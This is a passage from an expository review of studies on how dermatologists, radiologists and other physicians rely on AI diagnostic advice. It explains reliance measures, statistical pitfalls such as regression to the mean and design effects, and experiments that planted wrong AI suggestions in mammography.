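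More experienced dermatologists reported less trust and followed the AI less. The reduction in RAIR through lower trust was tiny, about 0.1 percentage points per year of experience, or roughly 3 points over 30 years. Dermatologists who were generally more willing to trust technology also relied on the AI more. Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and liking to think hard made no measurable difference.

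None of this establishes what causes reliance. Participants rated their trust after working with the AI, so someone may have trusted it less because it kept contradicting them. The investigators had also planned to test all the factors in one statistical model, but it fitted the data poorly, so they analysed the factors separately.

Experience made no detectable difference to the benefit. The 62 dermatologists with up to five years in the specialty improved by 0.7 percentage points and the other 161 by 1.1. The experiment was poorly suited to finding differences between individuals because the dermatologists averaged only six cases each for RAIR and two or three for RSR. With two cases, a person's RSR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

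### What agreement rates leave out

The dermatologists' final answers matched the AI's in about 67.5% of cases. Their initial answers, given without advice, had already matched the AI's in 63.5%. Roughly 94% of the final agreement therefore existed before they saw the advice, which moved them to the AI's answer in only 4% of cases.

Chance also produces agreement. If a dermatologist and an AI each call 90% of lesions benign, and their answers have nothing to do with each other, they will agree on 82% of lesions (81% where both say benign and 1% where both say malignant). Statisticians correct for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance actually occurred:

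> (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two agreed on 91% of lesions, the corrected figure would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. If they agreed on 82%, it would be zero.

When a user's first answer matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell from the answers whether the user relied on it. A dermatologist who answers "benign", sees that the AI also answered "benign" and keeps that answer may have been reassured by the AI or may have ignored it. For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases from its measures of reliance.

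The same holds when both are wrong, and the uncertainty matters more there. In 543 cases the dermatologist and the AI were both wrong and the dermatologist stayed wrong. By appearing to confirm the first impression, the AI could have ended doubts that might otherwise have led the doctor to ask a colleague or take a biopsy. RAIR and RSR exclude these 543 cases and the 2,847 in which both were right throughout, which together make up 63% of the experiment.

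Campagner and colleagues try to recover some of this information from changes in confidence. They count reliance as appropriate when a user who shares the AI's right answer becomes more confident, or when a user who shares its wrong answer becomes less confident. This is a reasonable use of data that other measures leave out, but the user in the second case still gives the wrong diagnosis, so the score can't be used to judge accuracy.

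### Three ways to count over-reliance

The two main conventions for counting over-reliance treat shared errors differently. They belong to what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional and appropriateness views of reliance. The traditional view considers only the advice and the final answer, while RAIR and RSR come from the appropriateness view. Two of the 22 experiments follow a third view, the dominance view, which concerns technology's power over its users and gives each of the eight outcomes its own name.

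These views give very different over-reliance rates for the dermatologists. On the traditional view, the rate is 56%, because they ended up wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases where the advice was wrong. On the appropriateness view, it is 14%, because they changed 82 of their 569 right first answers to wrong ones after wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides the 82 by all 1,953 initial disagreements, for a rate of 4%. Under-reliance also depends on the view taken. The dermatologists ended up wrong in 30% of all cases where the advice was right, but in 90% of those where their first answer was wrong.

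Another weakness of the traditional view is that its rate of appropriate reliance is the same as the accuracy of the final answers, because it classes every right final answer as appropriate reliance and every wrong one as over-reliance or under-reliance. The dermatologists' rate is 64.9%, and it would be the same if they had scored 64.9% without looking at the AI.

The dominance view keeps all the detail, but its names are confusing. Küper and colleagues use these names, so they call the 139 corrections "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers reserve "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice. The 2,847 cases where everyone was right from the start are likewise called "beneficial reliance", although there may have been no reliance at all.

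Researchers combine these measures in different ways. Of the 22 experiments, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR, and eight each under-reliance, agreement and switching. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so the dermatologist study is an uncommon test of how experts behave. Two of its investigators had earlier asked members of the public to assign paintings to their periods with an AI's help. The dermatologists had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR than those participants, but the tasks were too different to show that expertise was the reason.

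### Influence in four other medical tasks

Campagner and colleagues looked for measures that separate the effect of advice from existing agreement. Their influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the AI and the final answers, minus the same measure for the first answers. If chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.40 before the advice to 0.54 after it, the index is 0.14.

They applied the index and a dozen other measures to four earlier experiments, all of which recorded a first answer. Radiologists looked for knee injuries on MRI scans, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, clinicians in a cardiology study classified heart tracings (ECGs), and gastroenterologists and trainees assessed short endoscopy videos of the bowel. The odds ratio in the last column is the odds of a right decision with the AI divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no change.

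| Task | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Agreement rate | Moves to the AI's answer, as a share of all advice | Influence index | Odds ratio for a right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | 80% | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| ECG | 21 | 70% | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 | 78% | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Knee MRI | 12 | 80% | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | 1.06 |

Agreement was fairly high in every task but was a poor guide to the other measures in the table. It was highest in endoscopy, where the influence index was half that of the X-ray task. X-ray and MRI had almost the same agreement rate, but the orthopaedists switched to the AI's answer six times as often as the radiologists and gained far more from it. High agreement could also reflect shared mistakes. In the ECG task, 27% of the final answers that matched the AI's were wrong.

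The dermatologists resemble the MRI radiologists. They switched to the AI's answer after 4% of the advice, and their odds ratio was 1.05. But the radiologists had less to gain from the advice because they were already right 79% of the time, almost as often as their AI.

These figures vary in quality. The X-ray result comes from 84 decisions, with seven orthopaedists each assessing 12 images. The overall index of zero for MRI is hard to reconcile with the paper's subgroup values, which are all positive, from 0.03 to 0.18. The four groups add up to 314 clinicians, but the paper gives a total of 330.

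The influence index also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. In the X-ray task, orthopaedists with low confidence had the highest index of any group, 0.46, yet slightly more of their changes were for the worse than for the better. By contrast, novices in the ECG task who received only the AI's diagnosis switched to it 25% of the time, compared with 6% for experts, and more than four fifths of the novices' changes were improvements. In the X-ray task, residents (doctors still training in the specialty) switched to the AI's answer 27% of the time, more often than their seniors did, and their odds of a right decision roughly tripled. Endoscopy trainees also switched slightly more often than specialists, but the two groups gained about equally from the advice.

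Campagner and colleagues attribute the small effect in MRI to "self-anchoring bias", a preference for one's own judgement. They measure it with an odds ratio that compares how often users rejected correct advice that would have fixed their mistake with how often they accepted it. The ratio was 6.94 for the MRI task, the highest of their four tasks, and the same formula gives 11.4 for the dermatologists. The ratio describes behaviour well, but the data don't show that the behaviour is a bias. A radiologist who rejects correct advice may be stubborn, or may have looked at the scan again and still seen nothing there.

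### How far to trust a first answer

The switch rate, RAIR, RSR, weight of advice and influence index all require a first answer, so investigators who use a concurrent protocol can't calculate them. These investigators can still report accuracy, agreement and over-reliance in the traditional sense.

A sequential protocol records the clinician's first answer, but giving that answer may affect how they respond to the advice. The dermatologists had just marked their opinion on the scale, and the mark was still there when the advice arrived. They could keep it without effort, whereas changing it meant admitting a mistake, if only to themselves. The low RAIR and the high RSR are both what one would expect from people who tend to leave things as they are. Experiments with language models have varied who answers first, which measures the effect of order more directly.

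People's first answers may also become less independent of the AI as they use it. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 lay participants decided whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two versions of an AI, one of which was trained on data with too many dengue cases. The investigators noticed that repeated advice could shift the answers people gave before seeing the next piece of advice. A participant who has watched an AI diagnose dengue ten times may start the eleventh case with dengue in mind. If she then agrees with the AI, the usual measures show no influence.

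### Asking radiographers whether they would switch

Some researchers have asked users whether they would change their minds instead of observing whether they did. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 reporting radiographers, who in Britain have extra training to write diagnoses from X-rays. Each examined 18 sets of arm, hand or shoulder X-rays and gave a diagnosis. They then saw a heatmap overlay marking the areas that most affected the AI's output, followed by the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. Finally, they said whether this feedback would have changed their minds, and they could answer "maybe".

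Only two of the 12 said they would have switched in response to all of the AI's feedback, which the paper gives as 0.7%. The dermatologists actually moved to the AI's answer in about 4% of cases. This difference is weak evidence that people switch more than they admit, because the tasks, the AIs and the ways of counting all differ. Still, answers to a hypothetical question may be unreliable, because professionals may not like to say that a machine would have changed their diagnosis, or may not know whether it would have. Asking whether they would have switched also doesn't establish what their new answer would have been, or how far a hesitant user would have moved.

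The radiographers had little obvious reason to change their minds, since by the paper's count they agreed with the AI's verdict on 26 of the 30 examinations. They disagreed more often with its heatmaps, 45.8% of the time when the examination was abnormal. Those who agreed with the AI more also trusted it more. As with the dermatologists, it is unclear whether agreement led to trust or the reverse, because each radiographer rated the AI just after learning whether it shared their opinion.

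Even if Rainey and colleagues had observed the switches, scoring them would have been difficult. They had no established diagnoses for these images, so they used the radiographers' most common answer as the reference standard. Agreement among the 12 radiographers was only fair (0.23, corrected for chance) on the six examinations they all saw. If the AI had spotted a fracture that most of them missed, it would have been marked wrong, and a radiographer who changed her mind because of it would have been marked as making a negative switch.

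## Chest X-rays: how much the effect of AI varies between radiologists

The dermatologists gained one percentage point on average from AI advice, but each assessed too few lesions to show whether some gained much more than others. A later study of chest X-rays had enough readings to compare individuals. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, analysed the work of 140 radiologists on 324 patient cases and 15 diagnostic tasks. The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Their experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would improve.

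### The experiment

For each X-ray, the radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of findings such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. In half of the readings, they could also see the probabilities from CheXpert, an AI model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The protocol was concurrent, and the model's probabilities were shown without explanations or marks on the image. Before the experiment, the radiologists had read about the model's accuracy, looked at examples of its output and answered questions to show they understood the instructions.

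Of the 140 radiologists, 107 worked for companies that read scans remotely. Each read 60 cases, 30 with the AI and 30 without, and never saw the same case twice. The other 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam and read each of 60 cases four times, with and without the AI and with and without the patient's clinical history. At least two weeks passed before they saw a case again, to give them time to forget it.

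Five chest specialists also gave probabilities for every case, and their average served as the reference standard. A radiologist's error was the distance from that average. If the specialists' average was 95 and the radiologist said 80, the error was 15 points. The effect of the AI was the radiologist's average error without it minus that with it, so a positive number means the AI helped. This measure picks up small improvements, such as a move from 80 to 90, that a right-or-wrong score would miss. Its weakness, as in the radiographer study, is that the reference standard is only the opinion of other readers.

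### Real differences and noise

An AI can raise average accuracy while making many of its users less accurate. Suppose an AI raises accuracy by 2 points on average, and its effect on individual users follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. An effect of zero is then 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 standard deviations below the average. About 34% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the AI would make about a third of users less accurate. If the standard deviation were 1 point, the same average gain would leave only about 2% of users worse off.

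Investigators can only estimate these true effects, and the estimates are partly luck, because a radiologist may happen to get easy cases with the AI and hard ones without it. If every user truly gained exactly 2 points, but each person's measured gain had a standard error of 5 points, about 34% would again appear to do worse with the AI, even though it harmed none of them.

For this reason Yu and colleagues used empirical Bayes estimates, which pull each person's measured effect towards the group average. The method first estimates how much of the variation between people is real, by taking the variance that investigators observe and subtracting the variance they would expect from noise. Each person's estimate is then a weighted average:

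> (real variance × measured effect + noise variance × group average) ÷ (real variance + noise variance)

In the example with a real standard deviation of 5 points, a radiologist with a measured gain of 12 and a standard error of 5 would get an estimate of 7, halfway between her own result and the average of 2. With four times as many cases, her standard error would be 2.5 and her estimate 10.

After this adjustment, the effects in the chest X-ray study, averaged over all 15 findings, ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. These effects are small on a 100-point scale but larger relative to the radiologists' unaided errors, which averaged only 6 to 14 points. The errors were small because most of the findings are absent from most X-rays, so a radiologist who says a finding is absent will usually be nearly right. For the broader judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all,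 the effects ranged from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

Yu and colleagues also divided the radiologists at the median effect. The upper half gained 0.47 points and the lower half lost 0.36, and they report this difference as highly significant. That test adds little, because sorting people by an outcome always produces groups that differ on that outcome. The variation that remained in the estimates after the adjustment is better evidence that the effect really differs between radiologists. If the measured effects had varied no more than noise would predict, the adjustment would have pulled all the estimates to the average.

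### Who benefits

Yu and colleagues knew how long 136 of the radiologists had practised, whether they specialised in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. None of these characteristics predicted the effect of the AI across the 15 findings. The researchers then combined all three in a statistical model, which they fitted to half of the radiologists and used to predict the results of the other half. Radiologists predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, while those predicted to benefit less gained 0.09.

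Experience and the other characteristics may still have some influence, because each of the two gains has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. If the estimates are roughly independent, the radiologists with the better predictions could have gained up to 0.4 points more than the others, about half of the 0.83-point gap between the upper and lower halves. Even so, a hospital could not use these characteristics to choose who should have the AI.

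Hospitals might also expect weak readers to benefit most, since they have the most room to improve. A simple analysis of the data is unreliable evidence for this because it uses the same unaided readings to measure both the radiologist's skill and the benefit of the AI. In that analysis, each extra point of unaided error goes with about 0.36 points of extra benefit.

Suppose 100 equally skilled radiologists all have a true error of 10 points, with or without the AI. By luck, half score an error of 12 without the AI and half score 8. When they read with the AI, good and bad luck are spread evenly across both halves, so each half averages 10. The readers who looked weak seem to have improved by 2 points and those who looked strong seem to have got worse by 2, although the AI had no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

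Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. The relationship was then too weak to distinguish from zero, both overall and for each of the 15 findings after correction for multiple statistical tests. But radiologists who made smaller errors without the AI generally made smaller errors with it too.

Regression to the mean can mislead investigators who rank users by their unaided answers in the experiment itself. It doesn't affect comparisons between residents and senior doctors, because a doctor's job title doesn't depend on luck in the test. It therefore can't explain why residents gained so much in the experiment on spinal X-rays.

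The accuracy of the advice mattered far more than the radiologist's characteristics. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, as it was in about four fifths of readings, the AI reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their errors rose by 16.8 points. Radiologists usually still did better with the AI when its estimate was moderately too low, but did worse when it was more than 20 points too high. These were the model's real mistakes, so they may have occurred on confusing X-rays where radiologists were also easier to sway.

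### Planning a study when users differ

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several readers interpret the same cases, usually with and without the AI. The analysis treats both the readers and the cases as random samples from larger populations, so that the result applies to clinicians who did not take part. In its simplest form, the uncertainty of the average effect has three parts:

> variance of the average effect = (reader variance ÷ readers) + (case variance ÷ cases) + (residual variance ÷ (readers × cases))

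Reader variance is how much the AI's effect differs between readers, and case variance is how much it differs between cases. Adding cases reduces case variance's contribution and the third part, but not the contribution of reader variance. If the effect has a standard deviation of 5 points between readers, a study with five readers has a standard error of at least 5 ÷ √5 = 2.2 points, however many cases they read. That is more than the average gain of 2 points in the earlier example. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 2 points would take about 25 readers, even with unlimited cases.

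The allocation of cases also matters. In a fully crossed design, every reader sees every case both with and without the AI. Differences in readers' skill and in the difficulty of cases then cancel out, but readers may remember a case from the first time. Giving each reader new cases, as with the 107 remote radiologists, removes the memory problem, but the two conditions then involve different patients. In a clustered design, investigators assign each doctor or hospital to work either with or without the AI. This suits live evaluations, where doctors can't easily switch the AI on and off between patients, but differences in skill no longer cancel out and the study needs many more doctors.

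In any of these designs, readings by the same doctor tend to resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the total variation that lies between doctors. If 20 doctors read 30 different cases each and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the uncertainty grows by a factor called the design effect:

> 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.9

The 600 readings then give only as much information as 600 ÷ 3.9, or about 154, independent readings. An analyst who treated all 600 as independent would report a margin of error about half as large as it should be. Doubling the number of cases per doctor would raise the effective number only to 174, and with 20 doctors it could never exceed 200, however many cases each one read. Doubling the number of doctors would raise it to 308. Yu and colleagues allowed for the resemblance between readings by the same radiologist and between readings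 of the same patient.

### How far should the radiologists have moved?

Measures such as the switch rate show how far users moved towards the AI, but not how far they should have moved. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) address that question in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using an enlarged version of the same experiment. It now includes 227 radiologists, 35 of whom read 50 cases each in a sequential protocol. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

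The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these findings. When radiologists could see its output, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to it, but on average they became no more accurate. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4%, so they had useful information to add.

The AI's output reduced errors when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and increased them when it was uncertain. The increase is hard to reconcile with ideal reasoning, because a Bayesian, who revises beliefs according to the laws of probability and understands how reliable each source is, can't expect to do worse with more information when she can always ignore it.

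Bayesian updating is easiest to follow in odds. A radiologist who puts the chance of a finding at 20% is giving odds of 1 to 4. Suppose the AI then shows an output that is four times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent, even among cases that look the same to her. She should multiply her odds by four, which gives 1 to 1, or 50%. Agarwal and colleagues allow for imperfect updating by attaching a weight to each source:

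> log of final odds = b × log of the AI's evidence + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

The AI's evidence is the "four times as likely" figure. A Bayesian judges that evidence in light of what she already knows, and has b = 1 and d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of b = 0.26, much less than the d = 0.88 they gave their own opinion. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would end at about 30% instead of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and use "automation bias" only for giving the AI more weight than one's own information.

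The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's output as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone wouldn't explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the Bayesian answer than she started.

Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI then shows 40%. Taken alone, 40% is evidence for the finding, because it is well above 15%. But the AI has examined the same shadow, and if it usually gives more than 40% when such a shadow is real, its output should lower her estimate. If she ignores this overlap, she will raise her estimate instead. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect. They calculate that it would move radiologists'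 estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases the AI did increase their errors.

To estimate the Bayesian answer, the investigators could use only the 68 of 227 radiologists who had given probabilities for the same case with and without the AI. They then used a machine-learning model to estimate how often a finding was present for each combination of the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities. The version of the formula that includes both mistakes fitted the radiologists' answers best and was the only one to reproduce the harm from uncertain AI output.

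The Bayesian benchmark is demanding because it assumes knowledge of how the AI's errors overlap with each radiologist's own, which the radiologists could hardly have learned from 50 example cases. The estimates therefore measure the potential value of the information more than any carelessness by the radiologists. The investigators also did not preregister this part of the analysis, and their reference standard was again the opinion of the five specialists. The finding that uncertain output did harm depends much less on the Bayesian model, because it comes from comparing errors with and without the AI. It also held under several other definitions of the reference standard.

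Individual radiologists differed in both weights, and 48% of them became more accurate with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This is plausible, since a radiologist has to know how accurate she is to decide when to defer.

Pranav Rajpurkar, a member of both teams, says in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that AI assistance needs to be personalised. Without a dependable way to predict whom the AI will help, a hospital would have to test each radiologist with and without it, and the results would be noisy. In the enlarged experiment, the errors on individual readings had a standard deviation of about 28 points on a 100-point scale. If a radiologist read 30 different cases under each condition, her measured effect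 for one finding would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to detect a 2-point improvement. Reading the same cases under both conditions would reduce the noise, as long as she had forgotten them in between. Agarwal and colleagues instead propose dividing up the cases, with most read by either the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

### The wrong amount of reliance, or the wrong cases

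A user can lose accuracy by following the AI too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They point out a contradiction in earlier research. Teams that do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, yet investigators often find that most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which they count as over-reliance.

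Guo and colleagues measure reliance by the switch rate. They compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the case, and chooses the answer more likely to be right. Over-reliance means switching more often overall than this ideal decision-maker would. A user can therefore accept some wrong advice and still under-rely on the AI.

They next ask how well the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to switch exactly as often as the user did. The reliance loss is the amount by which this restriction lowers her score. The discrimination loss is the gap between her restricted score and the user's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The table shows both losses for the earlier example of 100 cases, in which perfect choices would score 95.

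| How the clinician settles the 35 disagreements | Switches | Score | Best score with that many switches | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 70 | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 17.5 on average | 77.5 | 87.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Always follows the AI | 35 | 85 | 85 | 10 | 0 |
| Usually knows whom to believe | 22 | 88 | 92 | 3 | 4 |
| Switches 25 times, but 10 of them wrongly | 25 | 75 | 95 | 0 | 20 |

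The clinician in the last row switches exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker would. Urging her to trust the AI either more or less would not help, because she needs a better way to tell when it is wrong.

By the same calculation, the dermatologists' main error seems to have been switching too rarely. In the 1,953 cases where their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched 221 times and finished with 626 right answers. They would have had 790 if they had chosen those 221 switches perfectly, and 1,953 if they had chosen correctly in every case, so about 88% of the shortfall was reliance loss. Their small discrimination loss doesn't show that they were good at choosing when to switch, since a user who never switches has no discrimination loss.

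Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments from outside medicine. In one, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with an AI's help. The original investigators suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did switch to the AI's answers too often, but that this only slightly worsened their performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. In another experiment, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers, which made the task a poor test of complementarity.

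The framework needs an estimate of what the ideal decision-maker could achieve. The 95 in the table is an upper limit, because it is achievable only if something in every case shows who is right, and some X-rays are ambiguous to everyone. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and choosing the better source for each group. They restrict the ideal decision-maker to the two answers on offer, which suits a yes-or-no diagnosis better than a probability, because the best probability may lie between the two or beyond both. The Bayesian analysis of the chest X-rays allows for this.

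### A study in which less experienced doctors gained more

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a separate group at a hospital in Chengdu, China, reached a different conclusion about experience. They recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels: doctors who had just finished residency, senior doctors from other specialties, haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each physician read the admission records of five patients with rare blood diseases and gave a diagnosis. The physicians answered again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, a language model, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

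Both groups of non-specialists improved significantly after seeing the list, and neither group of haematologists did. The haematologists had scored significantly higher at first, but the differences between the groups were no longer significant after they saw the list. Reading the model's reasoning did not significantly improve their scores further.

The evidence for an effect of experience is weaker than it looks. The investigators tested for improvement within each group but did not compare the gains directly, and a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the two gains differ. With seven physicians in a group, the lack of a significant difference afterwards is also poor evidence that the non-specialists had caught up. No physicians took a second look without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

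Physicians were much more likely to improve when the model's list contained the correct diagnosis (odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to 5,868). Much of this difference follows from how improvement was defined. The investigators counted an improvement only when a physician reached the correct diagnosis, and a list without that diagnosis was unlikely to help.

Still, a larger gain for non-specialists is plausible and compatible with the chest X-ray results. The haematology study compared doctors with very different knowledge. A doctor just out of residency may never have considered a disease such as POEMS syndrome, and seeing its name on a list may be all she needs. A consultant haematologist already has it in mind. The chest X-ray participants were all radiologists, and the analysis divided them at six years of experience. They all knew what an enlarged heart was, and the AI only gave them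 a second opinion on how likely it was. Extra years in the same job may do little to help a doctor judge when to believe a second opinion.

The studies also measured different things. Yu, Chen and colleagues looked for a change in each group's average score, while the chest X-ray team tried to predict which individuals would benefit. Residents could gain more than consultants on average even if many residents lost and many consultants gained. The haematology specialists also had little room to improve on a five-point scale. Both results are averages over right and wrong advice, so they could hide a benefit of experience when the advice is wrong. Experiments with mammograms test this possibility directly.

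### Does training help?

Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, studied training rather than experience. They asked 20 radiologists, including three residents, to assess seven CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The radiologists all first took a tutorial on what the AI did well and where it tended to fail. One version had only explanations to read, while the other also included questions with feedback. All the radiologists later saw the AI's conclusions, and half also saw features of each nodule, such as its size and shape, as an explanation.

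The tutorials raised the radiologists' average score on a test of the AI's abilities and limitations from 5.7 to 8.6 out of 11, and using the AI on the seven scans did not raise it further. But the radiologists used the AI's advice about equally often after either tutorial. In the 140 assessments, they changed their nodule count 27 times, their estimate of the probability of cancer 32 times and their recommended follow-up 12 times. The number of correct follow-up recommendations rose from 94 to 100. All the scans came from patients with lung cancer, so the experiment could not show whether the AI would also have caused false alarms.

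Unexpectedly, radiologists who saw the explanations trusted the AI less by the end. Some had noticed that it gave different probabilities of cancer to nodules with similar features. Ewals and colleagues think this loss of trust may have been appropriate.

This study also shows that user variability depends on the decision. Differences between radiologists accounted for about 3% of the variation in whether they changed the number of nodules, 7% for follow-up and 20% for the probability of cancer. The last figure is an intraclass correlation of 0.2, which gives a design effect of 2.2 when each radiologist reads seven scans. The 140 assessments of cancer risk therefore provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. The investigators had calculated that they needed 124, assuming a low correlation, so they could easily have missed a real difference between the tutorials.

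All 20 radiologists received training, as did all those in the chest X-ray experiments, so none of these studies shows how untrained radiologists would have used the same advice. A larger study of this kind wouldn't show it either, because it would still compare one tutorial with another.

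## Mammograms with wrong AI advice: measuring over-reliance

Investigators need many cases of wrong advice to test whether experience protects radiologists from it, but an AI that is right 95% of the time would make only about two mistakes in 40 cases. Investigators therefore often write the advice themselves, make it wrong in selected cases, and present it as the output of an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with 27 radiologists. When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time.

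### How investigators plant errors

In the simplest design, every participant sees the same wrong advice on the same cases. If those cases are hard, low accuracy on them may have little to do with the advice. Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing, for each participant, which cases get wrong advice. Each case then appears with right advice for some participants and wrong advice for others, so its difficulty affects both conditions equally. Researchers can also simulate a model with a consistent fault, such as one that diagnoses pneumonia too often in elderly patients.

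In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) made 8 of 30 suggestions wrong (27%). They wanted enough errors to study but not so many that radiologists would stop believing the AI. To keep the AI believable, they also made six of the eight errors small and told participants that the AI was real. Because they chose the error rate to suit the experiment, it doesn't measure how often a commercial product fails.

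Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. A real AI often fails on unusual or unclear images, which may confuse the radiologist too. An investigator can plant an error on an image that any real AI would get right, and a radiologist may find that error easier to catch.

### The mammography experiment

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 mean nothing looks suspicious, category 3 usually leads to an early repeat scan, and categories 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. A rating that is too high can cause an unnecessary biopsy, and one that is too low can delay a cancer diagnosis.

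The 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from the simulated AI. The first ten were a training set in which every suggestion was right. For the other 40, 28 suggestions were right and 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice (standard deviation) | Correct ratings with wrong advice (standard deviation) | Correct ratings per 12 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
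| Inexperienced | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) | 5.5 |

The three groups' accuracy was within 3 percentage points when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high. Each group had only nine members on average, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The drop in accuracy within each group when the advice was wrong is much too large to be chance.

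The drop does not show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the radiologists had the AI's suggestions for all 50 mammograms. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% correctly without help, the 60-point gap would mean that right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the same gap would mean a gain of about 40 points and a loss of about 20.

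Rezazade Mehrizi's team, which included Dratsch, came closer to measuring unaided accuracy. Their 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms and had to click a button to see the AI's suggestions. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when they saw correct suggestions, 28% when they saw wrong ones and 61% when they didn't click. Compared with not clicking, accuracy was 17 points higher with correct suggestions and 33 points lower with wrong ones, but these gaps may not measure the effect of the advice because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Many of the ratings they got right without it were on clearly normal or clearly abnormal mammograms. If they mostly skipped the AI on easy cases, their unaided accuracy on all the cases would have been below 61%, and wrong advice would have lowered accuracy by less than 33 points.

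Even if the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were harder than the other 28, that is unlikely to explain most of the gap in Dratsch's results, because hard images alone would not make people err in the direction of the advice. In the experiment with 92 radiologists, half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half too low. The radiologists' ratings were too low 73% of the time when the AI's suggestion was too low, and too high 58% of the time when it was too high.

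The ten right suggestions at the start may have added to the effect. If a radiologist initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely for the AI, her best estimate after ten right suggestions out of ten is 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. In the next 40 cases, the AI's accuracy was 70%. She could discover this only by disagreeing with the AI and being confident that she was right, which is hardest for a beginner. However, *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer’s disease?*, a review, describes an experiment in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones.

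### From 30% errors to 5%

The results allow a rough estimate of how accurate the radiologists would be with a better AI, as long as they responded to right and wrong advice in the same way:

> expected accuracy = (share of right advice × accuracy with right advice) + (share of wrong advice × accuracy with wrong advice)

For inexperienced radiologists, this gives about 62% if the AI is wrong in 30% of cases (0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8) and about 77% if it is wrong in 5% (0.95 × 79.7 + 0.05 × 19.8).

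Very experienced radiologists would score about 71% with the first AI and 80% with the second. Their lead over the inexperienced group would also shrink, from 9.5 points to less than 4. A study that used an accurate AI and reported only average scores could easily miss a large effect of experience on how radiologists respond to wrong advice.

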